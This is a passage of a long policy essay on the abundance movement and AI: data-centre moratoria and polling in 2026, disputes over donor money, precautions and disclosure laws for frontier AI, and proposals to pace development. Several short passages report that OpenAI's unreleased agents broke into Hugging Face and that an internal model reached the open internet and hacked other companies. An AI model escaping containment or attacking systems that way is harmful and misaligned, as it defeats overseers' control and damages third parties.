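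Klein wasn't assuming that government would be benign. *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (Klein, 2023), published two weeks earlier, quoted the writer Ted Chiang's view that most fears of AI are really fears of what capitalism will do with it. Klein added that there is also plenty to worry about when the state controls technology.

### Preparing the state in 2025

By March 2025 Klein was talking less about whether to slow AI down and more about what government should do with it. Cowen interviewed him that month, and wrote in Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Ezra Klein* (2025) that he had tried to push Klein in a libertarian direction as a sign of respect. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can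 do most intellectual work, and suggested layoffs as the first step.

Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, DOGE, was then firing federal employees, and some people defended this as preparation for AGI. Klein asked what the AI would do. Somebody has to give it instructions and decide what counts as success, he said, and this is an alignment problem even for an ordinary office system that will never threaten anyone's life. Until the government decides what it wants from AI, it can't know which employees it will still need.

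Klein used drug development as his example. He expected that within five to ten years AI tools would design molecules much more likely to get through trials. The rest of the system would then have to handle more good candidates, when it was already very hard to find enough laboratory animals and human volunteers. Researchers working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses had told him how much time they spent looking for monkeys.

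A hypothetical example shows when this bottleneck matters. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 drugs a year but can test only 100, and one in ten of those works, yielding ten new medicines. If AI produces 10,000 proposals of the same quality, the number of medicines stays at ten. If AI doubles the success rate, the same trials yield 20 medicines, and if the country also triples its trial capacity, it gets 60. Better candidates are valuable even without reform, but most of the possible gain in this example comes from expanding trial capacity, which is separate from building more powerful AI.

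Cowen accepted that the drug regulator might need more staff, but he thought the government could take them from elsewhere. The image-generating company Midjourney had only eight people at the peak of its innovation, and he didn't see why large parts of the government couldn't also run on a few people directing AI systems. Klein agreed that this should be true in theory, but he wanted to see it working before anyone fired people at the Social Security Administration. He also knew people at the federal consumer protection bureau who had recovered money for scam victims, and he expected AI to make scams easier just as those people were losing their jobs.

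Klein and Cowen agreed on more than it first seems. Klein called the civil service rules archaic and said they make it much too hard to hire, fire and reorganise. They disagreed about which step should come first. Cowen worried that cautious reform never happens, since earlier administrations had tried it and achieved little. Klein worried that some mistakes take years to undo, because the government had fought long bureaucratic battles to recruit some of the specialists it was now dismissing. Both worries are reasonable, but Klein's order does less harm if AI turns out to be slower or clumsier than expected, since the government will only have paid some salaries for longer than necessary.

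### A public agenda for AI

On 31 May 2026 *The New York Times* published Klein's article "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". Klein thought the policy debate had concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what AI might do for the public. But in passages that an aggregator quotes under a different title, *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, he also asked what happens if future systems slip out of our control, and called such dangers "real, or at least plausible."

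According to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), which prints a summary of the article by Anthropic's model Claude, he argued that public benefits won't arrive automatically and asked for:

- a publicly controlled AI model at or near the frontier
- subsidised computing power for universities and public agencies, which are falling further behind institutions like Goldman Sachs
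- guaranteed government purchases of AI-based solutions to public problems, on the pattern of Operation Warp Speed
- AI systems that help people find their way through government services
- public money for new, clean datasets

The case for the datasets is the strongest. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins very well from the Protein Data Bank, which has had public money since the 1970s. A company would have had little reason to start such a collection so long before anyone could use it this way. But the scientists who started it weren't planning for AI either, so the example supports paying for good public data in general more than it supports the idea that governments can foresee what AI will be good for. Several projects in *The Launch Sequence*, such as the data for detecting new pathogens, follow the same idea.

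Guaranteed purchases should work where the government can describe the product in advance. It can promise to buy an antibiotic that kills a particular resistant bacterium and pay nothing if no one develops one. It would struggle to write a similar contract for better schools.

The public model is the boldest proposal and the hardest to defend. It would give universities and agencies an alternative to a few companies, and perhaps a system whose aims voters could influence. But it would also give the state control of a very powerful technology, which Klein warned about in 2023, and a public agency would have no better solution to alignment than the companies. To stay near the frontier, the agency would have to train a new model each time the companies advanced, so it would join the race Klein used to complain about. The other four proposals could do a lot of good with existing AI models, even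 if nobody built a stronger one for several years.

Klein's emphasis has changed since 2023. According to the summary, he now says that AI is here regardless and that the question is who directs it and for whom. That sounds a bit like the fatalism he used to criticise, although accepting that AI exists doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed for the next model. He wrote the article before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

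### Where Thompson differs

The New Republic, which is hostile to the abundance movement, calls Thompson an enthusiastic fan of AI who wants to win over sceptics, but acknowledges that he has also written about the technology's downsides. The Revolving Door Project says that by October 2025 he seemed to be noticing how much money the AI companies were losing, which is a doubt about AI as a business. Klein has mostly doubted whether people can control AI and whether they will have time to adjust to it.

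They also seem to differ on how much government should do itself. In his interview with DiResta and colleagues, Thompson endorsed a remark by John Maynard Keynes that government shouldn't take on what private companies already do just to do it a little better. He said nobody needs a federal rival to the burrito chain Chipotle. He preferred that government set goals and let others compete to reach them. For example, he credited a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, with starting the modern self-driving car industry in the early 2000s.

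Guaranteed purchases and public datasets fit this rule well. A public frontier model doesn't, unless it can do something that companies can't or won't. Klein could answer that no company will build a model that puts the public's interests ahead of its owners'. Thompson was talking about science policy and fast food rather than Klein's proposal, so he may well accept that answer.

Thompson is less sure than Klein about which goals to choose. When asked how to get the most important scientific breakthroughs faster, he said nobody has any idea, and that the research agencies should run more experiments on their own methods. They could award some grants by lottery, or give young scientists 10 or 15 years of money with no conditions. He might reasonably want the same approach for AI, where the government could run several small programmes and compare their results before committing to a large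 one.

### A movement without an agreed line

The organised movement hasn't agreed on a position. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 Abundance conference, recalled being asked for the abundance line on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." But The New Republic, which reported his answer, also found about as much on AI as on housing in the conference schedule. One of the main speakers was Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Inclusive Abundance, a group that organises and maps the movement, made AI one of its five core policy areas and left out transit, though it said it would add it in its 2026 report.

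Just after the November midterm elections, Breakthrough Journal (2026) published the conference producer's essay on five arguments the movement hasn't settled. He expects AI to change who pays for science as well as what scientists can do. Trust in publicly funded research is falling, he says, and philanthropists are stepping in, increasingly with money made from AI. He mentions Stripe's announcement last summer of a $500 million project to eliminate respiratory infections.

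Klein wants governments to choose the public purposes of AI and pay for them, whereas the essay describes donors choosing the purposes and building the institutions themselves. Donors can start next month without persuading a legislature, but voters can't remove them. By the essay's own account, even a large increase in abundance philanthropy would also be small compared with federal spending.

Pethokoukis, whom Klein counts as an ally on the right, also likes the idea that people can shape AI. In Faster, Please!'s *OpenAI*, he welcomed a white paper in which OpenAI proposed an industrial policy for the age of AI. He thought the paper was partly public relations, but was glad that it rejected the idea that technology alone determines what happens. If OpenAI can say that people can shape AI as comfortably as Klein can, saying so doesn't reveal much about anyone's position. It matters more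 whether they would support a specific measure that a large AI company would oppose.

### The dispute over industry money

Critics on the left think the movement's vagueness about AI is convenient for its donors. The New Republic argues that much, if not most, of the money for abundance organising is closely linked to powerful people in Silicon Valley. It also argues that some of these people see the movement as a way to get data centres built without much democratic oversight. The table separates some of the ties the magazine reports from the claims those ties would need to support.

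| Tie reported by The New Republic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Patrick Collison of Stripe provided $60 million, half of an abundance fund at Open Philanthropy | Whether the money favours AI; Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for research on extinction risk |
| John Arnold, whose foundation supports abundance groups, joined Meta's board to advise on energy for data centres | Whether he supports energy reform because of Meta; he made his fortune in energy trading |
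| Two trade associations that represent technology firms sponsored the 2025 conference | Whether sponsors influenced the programme |
| Cheri Bustos, who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, now leads a new group aligned with abundance | What the group will say about AI |

These are factual claims about gifts, jobs and sponsorships that other people can check. Some of the numbers look more damning than they are. For example, the article's lobbying figures for 2025, over $11 million for Oracle and just under $3 million for OpenAI, are the companies' totals, not payments to Bustos or to any abundance group.

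The claim that the movement serves the AI industry is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The New Republic acknowledges that The Argument, a magazine with money from Arnold, Collison and Open Philanthropy, has published several good articles criticising Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI. The Revolving Door Project relies mainly on interviews in which Klein repeatedly said he wanted to repair a "dysfunctional relationship" between liberals and technology. But his complaint was that the left's anger at technology companies had led it to give up on technology, and someone can want the technology without wanting the companies to own or govern it. For example, a public frontier model would compete with OpenAI, and profit-sharing would take money from it.

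The industry also pursues its aims more directly, through election spending. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Andreessen, fellow venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife another $25 million. She sums up the network's beliefs as "AI means abundance" and opposition to regulation, which helps explain why its cause is easy to confuse with that of abundance writers. By her figures, super PACs on the industry's side spent $27.9 million in the midterms, while those that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million.

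In Breakthrough Journal, the conference producer answers the critics by saying that abundance groups receive tens of millions of dollars a year by one hostile estimate, compared with about $3 billion for the democracy movement, $7 billion for the women's movement and $9 billion for the climate movement. He calls the criticism hypocritical because billionaires fund most of those movements too. The New Republic puts the figure for abundance groups at hundreds of millions but doesn't give a period, so both figures may be right.

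This deals with the charge that the abundance movement is unusually well funded, but the critics' stronger charge is that some of its donors would profit from its policies. He largely concedes this, writing that the movement is often "aligned with the interests of capital" and needn't apologise for it. He also repeats an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could create up to $100 billion of new philanthropic money, much of it held by people who already like abundance and progress. If 1% of that $100 billion went to abundance groups, they would receive $1 billion, more than ten years of their present funding on the hostile estimate, and AI fortunes could have far more influence on the movement than they do now.

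Neither side's figures are much evidence of whether the arguments are right. The Protein Data Bank helped AI researchers regardless of who sponsors a conference, and the book's account of profit-sharing would be just as incomplete if no technology donor knew of it. Money is more likely to affect which subjects a movement discusses. It could help explain why a conference on scarcity spends as much time on AI as on housing, though the donors may have found people who already shared their interests.

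AI companies' money matters most to Klein's own proposal that government decide what AI is for. When Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler which objection to abundance troubled him most, Klein named the problem of voice, or how citizens can object to decisions that harm them. Governments hold public comment periods so that the public can take part, he said, but the people who know how to use them are lobbyists and organised interests. A government deciding what AI is for would hear from the same people, and AI companies can afford to hire many lobbyists.

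## Data centres as a test of the politics of building

Large majorities don't want a data centre nearby, and during 2026 governors, legislators and city councils began to respond by halting construction. Abundance writers have argued for years against this sort of opposition when it blocked homes and power lines. But data centres house computers for AI, which many voters distrust and some of these writers also find alarming.

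### The same procedures, a different building

The New Republic calls the movement's position a glaring contradiction. Abundance writers blame shortages on procedures such as public meetings, air quality standards and public interest lawsuits, and residents now use the same procedures to delay tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres. As an example of building without such obstacles, the magazine cites Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI started running a data centre before going through the permit process. The site polluted a neighbourhood that already had bad air. More than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, so even some members of the city council didn't know what was happening.

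Memphis is a good argument for pollution limits and against secrecy, but an abundance writer can accept both points. Under a fixed emissions limit, a builder knows what to do, rather than having to wait for a review with no end date.

The point about who is objecting is harder to answer. The usual case for overriding local vetoes on housing is that the neighbours, who put up with the noise, get a say, while the people who would have lived in the new homes don't. Supporters of more housing therefore want states to decide, because a state government answers to both groups. But several states have now decided against data centres, at least for a while. Opponents of a statewide pause can't dismiss it as a few neighbours overruling everyone else, so they have to argue that the majority is wrong.

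### What the polls found

Opinion on data centres changed very quickly. The economics writer Noah Smith collected most of the polls below in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026). The last two come from The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*.

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News, August 2025 | A data centre near the respondent | 43% support, 42% oppose |
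| Heatmap News, 2026 | The same | 21% support, 71% oppose |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Data centres in the respondent's area | 71% oppose |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | A new data centre in the respondent's community | 60% oppose |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | Effect on the country | 23% good, 48% bad |
| *The New York Times* | Construction of AI data centres | 61% oppose |
| Data for Progress | A moratorium of at least a year | 63% support |

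Gallup's figure is higher than its record for opposition to a local nuclear power plant, which was 63% in 2001. The two YouGov questions show that only part of this opposition to data centres is reluctance to live next to a large building, because people who think data centres are bad for the country outnumber those who think they are good for it by two to one.

Fewer people want an outright ban. In the *New York Times* poll, 38% of the opponents favoured one and 56% preferred limits and regulations. That works out at about 23% of all voters for a ban and 34% for limits.

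### Pauses, bills and an election

New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits on 14 July 2026 for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline, though people usually call it a one-year moratorium. It lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Abundance writers complain about this kind of open-ended review. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid in May. If companies built all of them and ran them constantly, they would use as much electricity as about 10 million homes.

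Texas was a bigger surprise. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, suspended data-centre approvals in August, and in November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had proposed a temporary ban of her own. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* gives an analyst's estimate that Texas accounts for 25% to 30% of capacity due to open by 2030. Hinojosa has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, a majority of the Texas Senate has signed a bill that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027.

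Opponents of data centres did well in the 2026 midterm elections. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count in which 46 of the 47 local measures decided during the year favoured tighter control. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 12 of the 34 winning governors it covers support a ban or moratorium. Few voters chose a candidate mainly because of data centres, though. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, published by KSL) reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters.

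Support for a data centre moratorium has since grown in New Mexico. When state representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed one in July, colleagues told her it was "dead on arrival." By December, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), legislators were discussing a pause of perhaps 18 months, and the governor-elect had promised to order one on her first day. Lara Cadena worries that the moratorium's newer supporters will weaken the rules that follow. One of them was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI.

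Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building or expanding AI data centres. The moratorium would last until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence," according to the text quoted in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Nation adds that this legislation would also have to share out the wealth AI creates, protect electricity customers and let affected communities reject a project. A group of House Democrats campaigned for the bill again on 17 November. The bill probably can't pass soon, even though Democrats won both chambers. Among 393 winning candidates for Congress, Data Center Watch found only 61 who supported any ban or moratorium, including local ones, and President Trump is perhaps the industry's biggest champion.

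Representative Ro Khanna's alternative, the Data Center Bill of Rights, is a resolution with no legal force. It lists ten rights, including a community's right to turn a project down and to demand enforceable benefits from a developer. It would also protect statewide pauses until a state has passed adequate laws. Khanna's approach is milder than Ocasio-Cortez's in one respect, since it stops nothing by itself, but it would give every community a veto, the arrangement abundance writers have fought hardest in housing. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill at least leaves the main decision to a national legislature.

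California chose to regulate data centres rather than pause them, passing seven laws in September on how they get approval, power and water. Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook* (2026) says the laws largely build on commitments the industry was already making, known as "buy, bring or build." San Francisco and Oakland still imposed 45-day moratoria within weeks.

### Yglesias's rule

Matthew Yglesias, writing from the abundance side in Slow Boring's *The data center backlash isn't just NIMBYism*, would let a company build a data centre only if it agrees to terms that leave electricity customers better off overall. Some projects would go ahead on those terms and others wouldn't. Since the terms already deal with electricity prices, he thinks a ban makes no economic sense.

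Yglesias therefore looks for another reason why bans are popular. He had expected companies to find plenty of towns that wanted the tax revenue, so that local refusals wouldn't matter much. But people have supported statewide bans on data centres, whereas hardly anyone objects to an apartment building four hours' drive away. Almost everyone also agrees that people need homes, including those who fight a particular block of flats, but there is no such agreement about AI. He thinks people are moderately sceptical about AI's effect on their own lives and more sceptical about its effect on society, and that this makes them readier to believe the other complaints about data centres.

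The YouGov figures fit his explanation. But some of Gallup's respondents gave practical reasons, with 18% citing water, 18% energy use and 15% higher bills. Someone uneasy about AI may find it easier to mention water, though these answers could also be true. Smith argues that data centres use little water because they recycle most of it. The Nation says a large one can use up to 5 million gallons a day. Both can be right, because an amount that is small nationally may still matter a great deal to a Texas rancher whose supply is running low.

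### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Electricity bills cover the fixed cost of power plants and lines, which hardly changes with the amount of electricity people use, and the cost of producing or buying the power itself. A new data centre lowers other customers' bills by paying part of the existing fixed costs. But it can also raise those bills if it needs new plants and lines or pushes up the market price of power.

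Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the power itself adds 4 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,400. Then a new data centre uses another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours.

| What happens | Fixed cost per kWh for households | Cost of power per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
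|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 10 cents | 4 cents | $1,400 |
| The system has room to spare, and everyone pays the same rate | 8 cents | 4 cents | $1,200 |
| New plants and lines add $400 million a year, shared by all | 11.2 cents | 4 cents | $1,520 |
| The data centre pays the $400 million, plus $50 million towards the old system | 9.5 cents | 4 cents | $1,350 |
| Everyone shares the $400 million, and then the data centre closes | 14 cents | 4 cents | $1,800 |
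| The lines have room to spare, but power is short and its price rises | 8 cents | 7 cents | $1,500 |

If everyone pays the same rate, households gain when the new equipment adds less than $250 million a year in costs and lose when it adds more. Yglesias's rule would require something like the fourth row, where the data centre pays a total of 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that finds this too expensive can build elsewhere or decide not to build.

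The fifth row is a reason to make the company commit to years of payments before anyone builds for it, because an AI company may fail long before a power plant wears out. The last row is harder to deal with, because every household pays more for power even though the data centre has paid its full share of the lines. The extra money goes to whoever owns the existing power stations. To satisfy the rule in that case, a company would have to add new supply of its own or cut its use when power is short. A regulator would also have to judge what bills would have been without the data centre, which companies and consumer groups will argue about for years.

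### The evidence on prices and jobs

The best recent study, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, by the economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente, Joyce Chow and Diana Van Patten, compares American counties. Companies like to build where the economy is already growing, so a simple comparison would attribute to data centres some growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, the study uses old advantages that have little to do with recent growth, such as terrain where long-distance cable was cheap to lay, and combines them with the growth of data centres outside the United States. The economists confirmed that this method didn't systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion.

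One paper found that data centres raised employment, construction jobs and wages. An earlier summary of the paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026) reprinted in full, also reported higher house and electricity prices. The electricity finding weakens the claim by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that most of the alarm about water and power is nonsense. But the finding reflects the terms on which utilities served data centres in the past, few of which would have passed Yglesias's test, so it doesn't show that data centres must raise bills.

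Other evidence on bills is weaker. Average bills in Pennsylvania, where companies have been building data centres fast, rose 13% in a single year, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Demand from data centres does raise wholesale prices where supply is short, but the same article dates the affordability problem to before the boom. Some states have legislated without waiting for better estimates. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* lists new laws to protect electricity customers in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey, and a federal Ratepayer Protection Act has got through committee.

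Economists also disagree about how much local people gain. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* found fewer jobs than the industry claims, no effect on wages, and home prices 2% to 5% higher, which helps owners but not tenants. Paul Krugman argues that corporations have never spent so much to create so few jobs. Smith (2026) replies in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that construction employment has risen since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need. That pattern is suggestive, but national job figures can't show how many of those workers would otherwise have been building something else.

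### Smith's case against a ban

Smith's main argument is that a national ban on data centres, or bans in nearly every state, would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and damage their retirement savings. He didn't worry much when only Democratic states were restricting data centres, since companies could build in Texas instead, but he gave this warning after Texas paused too. In *Will data centers crash the economy*, Smith (2025) had put the boom at roughly 1.2% of GDP, about the size of the telecommunications boom in 2000, and it has grown a good deal since.

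Estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth vary widely. In September 2025 an investment officer at Morgan Stanley, quoted by Fortune (2025), put the contribution at about one percentage point. S&P Global calculated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a point larger than if investment had followed its earlier trend. The research firm Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, says AI investment added only about 0.3 points in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. The estimates probably differ in part because a chip made in Taiwan counts as American investment but not as American output.

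Capital Economics also estimates that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth. If the effect is proportional, halving the spending would take off about half a point, which would hurt but wouldn't by itself cause a recession in a normal year. A ban on new sites would slow growth less at first, because companies could finish the projects they have already started.

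The larger danger is in the stock market. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, notes that the boom supports the economy through share prices as well as investment, since people spend more when their shares rise. American shares have nearly doubled in three years. If a national ban made investors give up on AI, the fall in spending could be far larger than the loss of construction alone. "Blow up" therefore overstates the direct effect, but a sudden ban might come close to it by causing a crash.

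The boom may also end even if voters do nothing to stop it. An economist at Capital Economics told CBS News that current investment would make sense only if the big AI companies earned about $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely. If he is right, slower building now could mean a smaller crash later. Smith himself wrote in 2025 about the chance that data centres would crash the economy. His argument works well against stopping construction all at once, but it gives little reason not to make construction slower and more expensive, as Yglesias's rule would.

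Smith even thinks limits make sense in the long run. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people, who can continue to earn a living from them. But people and AI both need energy, and if AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith suggests either redistributing the income from AI or reserving some natural resources for human use. Data centres already use more than 7% of American electricity. Longmont, Colorado, has adopted something like his second idea on a small scale. According to McGuireWoods (2026), it limits data centres to 5% of the regional grid's capacity.

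### Blocking data centres to make AI safer

Some supporters of a moratorium care less about electricity bills than about AI itself. Their best argument is that data centres are the part of the industry a government can most easily control, because nobody can hide a building that uses as much power as a city, while software can cross a border in seconds. A national moratorium would also give Congress something to bargain with. AI companies now have little reason to want a strict safety law, but they would have a very good reason if they couldn't build until one passed. Public pressure does seem to influence them. Soon after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules about construction, though not about what its models can do.

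Yglesias calls the location of data centres a "very weak lever" for AI policy. He says Portugal could refuse every data centre and AI would still change the lives of Portuguese people. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, calls the control a state gains from a moratorium largely an illusion, since companies will build in other states what New York refuses. Her argument weakens somewhat as more large states adopt moratoriums, and a federal one would prevent companies from simply moving to another state. They could still build abroad, where American officials would find it harder to inspect the data centres.

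Even a complete national freeze might take a long time to affect the most capable models. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its computers to train its next model and the rest to serve customers. If it can't add more, it can still make the training run ten times larger by taking computers away from customers. If training runs quadruple in size every year, that would sustain their growth for about 20 months. The company probably wouldn't go that far, because it would lose a lot of revenue, but customers would feel the shortage well before researchers did. The company might also take computers from safety research, and in Gan's model a delay reduces the risk only if companies use the extra time for that research. But a freeze would also limit how many AI agents could run at once, which is some protection if the danger comes from large numbers of them acting together.

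The existing state pauses are even less suitable as a precaution against catastrophe, because they end when officials have dealt with water, power and noise. A data centre with clean energy, recycled water and generous payments to its neighbours would pass all these tests and could still train a model that nobody can control. Collier's account of nuclear power, in which fear of weapons spread to power stations, may fit this case too. People who fear what AI might do may be opposing data centres because those are the part of AI they can vote against.

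The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill avoids that mismatch by making the end of the moratorium depend on a law about AI. But the condition is vague and could fail in two ways. Congress could pass a weak law, declare the public safe and let construction restart. Or it might never agree on a law, which would turn the temporary moratorium into a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

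## Which precautions these writers accept and which they reject

People who oppose a ban on data centres can still want AI companies to take precautions. Within progress studies, the clearest list of acceptable precautions is Jason Crawford's, from his June 2024 exchange with Collier. The table lists them and adds who would decide, under each one, whether a new model goes ahead.

| Measure | Crawford's view | Who decides |
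|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing before release | For | The company |
| Monitoring of models in use | For | The company |
| Responsible scaling policies | For | The company, under rules it wrote earlier |
| Defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | For | No decision needed |
| A new agency that must approve each model | Against | The agency |
| Proof of safety before release | Against | The agency |
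| Licences for chips, computer clusters or training runs | Against | Whoever issues the licences |

A company with a responsible scaling policy promises to add certain safeguards once its models reach certain abilities. Crawford wants defences against pandemics and cyberattacks whether or not the threat comes from AI.

One rule explains nearly everything in the table. Crawford welcomes a precaution if it deals with a specific danger, if people can revise it as they learn, and if it gives nobody the power to stop AI in general. A tester can find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and can improve the test next time. An agency that demands proof of safety isn't testing for a specific danger, and it could refuse any model, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm. Crawford also objects that enforcing licences for chips would take a "draconian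 global tracking regime."

Collier mentions that people in AI safety sometimes ask whether their own principles would have meant delaying the printing press. Crawford's rule wouldn't have, because nobody in 1450 could have named the danger. But that is also a reason to doubt the rule. Michael Nielsen worries about dangers that nobody can describe yet, and a rule that requires a specific danger offers little protection against those.

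The bigger weakness is that every measure Crawford accepts leaves the decision with the company. A company that finds a fault a week before a launch, when a rival is also about to launch, has a strong reason to call it minor. Collier thinks competent regulators can be good for an industry and gives aviation as an example. Crawford could answer that aviation regulators learned their standards from decades of crashes, whereas an AI regulator would have to invent its own.

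Testing before release also comes too late for some accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI hadn't released. Crawford wrote his list two years earlier, when AI systems could do much less on their own.

### Klein's way of slowing AI down

Ezra Klein was willing to ask for more precautions. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), he said politicians could win by requiring a system to meet some standard before release, but he didn't think telling AI companies to slow down would work. Meeting the standard would itself take time.

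Klein's example was interpretability, the ability to explain why an AI system produces what it does. Developers couldn't explain any major system of the day, so a strict requirement would have ruled them all out. Klein thought Congress could win a fight over such a requirement, though he admitted that explaining the systems might turn out to be impossible. Senator Chuck Schumer had also been warned of this but kept explainability in his plans for regulation.

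This requirement breaks Crawford's rule because it doesn't specify a danger and because a standard that nobody can meet works like a ban. Klein compared it to making builders of nuclear plants take their time instead of cutting corners, but he conceded that in America "you kind of can't build a nuclear power plant at all," which is the outcome Crawford expects from a requirement like this.

The best argument for Klein's idea is that companies pay for the research they need to sell their products. If they couldn't sell a system they didn't understand, they would spend far more on understanding it. Klein also suggested applying the requirement to particular uses of AI. For example, a law could let a benefits office use only systems that can explain why they refused a claim. Crawford might accept that version too, because it addresses a specific danger without restricting the rest of the industry.

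Klein's other proposal was to make AI developers liable for harm they could reasonably have predicted, tested for or prevented. In the same way, the maker of a microwave oven isn't responsible if someone hits you with it, but is responsible if it explodes when a four-year-old presses all the buttons at once. In 2023 Klein didn't think AI models could give real help with biological weapons, but he said that once they could, it would be negligent to release one whose safeguards users could easily get around. Courts would decide afterwards what was reasonable, so no official would have to approve a model in advance.

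Klein expected Congress to act only when something went wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. He thought politicians would then pick up whatever ideas were already around, so he advised people worried about AI to publish detailed proposals early, so that critics could test them. Something did go wrong in 2026, and detailed proposals were available. Klein was less accurate about the politics of slowing down. Voters were quite willing to back a halt, although most of the halts they backed were on construction.

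### State laws and federal bills

In 2024, California came close to enacting a law in the spirit of Klein's proposals. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and would have let the state sue them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act rely more on disclosure. Both require frontier AI companies to publish the frameworks they use to manage catastrophic risk, including for models they use only internally.

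The Institute for Progress, or IFP, examined the two laws in a long report of August 2026 and found a large gap. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. SB 53 does protect some whistleblowers. IFP wants Congress to go further, and it discusses three federal bills:

- The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, and to send it regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.
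- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that showed, unprompted, that it could automate or greatly speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect employees who report security flaws, lawbreaking or dangers to the public.

IFP says the disclosure provisions in these bills would work as intended. It doesn't discuss the FRONTIER Act's broader regulatory provisions, so it doesn't endorse the bill as a whole. IFP would also require companies to publish the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. It doesn't ask Congress to override state AI laws in any of its 23 headline recommendations.

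IFP wants to raise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's centre for AI expertise and evaluation, to at least $84 million a year. It would also give CAISI a direct line to a senior official and let it place staff inside AI companies. Crawford said in 2024 that the government should avoid creating agencies to regulate AI. IFP's plan is mostly consistent with that, because CAISI already exists and would give advice rather than approvals. But IFP also wants CAISI to write guidelines on how much risk is unacceptable, and the centre could later gain the power to enforce them.

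IFP differs most from Crawford on tracking chips. It wants the government to track where American chips go, and intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. Crawford feared a tracking system that would support licences for everyone. IFP mainly wants to check on other countries, but much of the system would be the same.

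### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed with an essay on 12 September, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early signs of AI improving itself.

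Amodei wanted to slow progress without stopping it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He hadn't signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought models then were too weak to need one. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the new essay.

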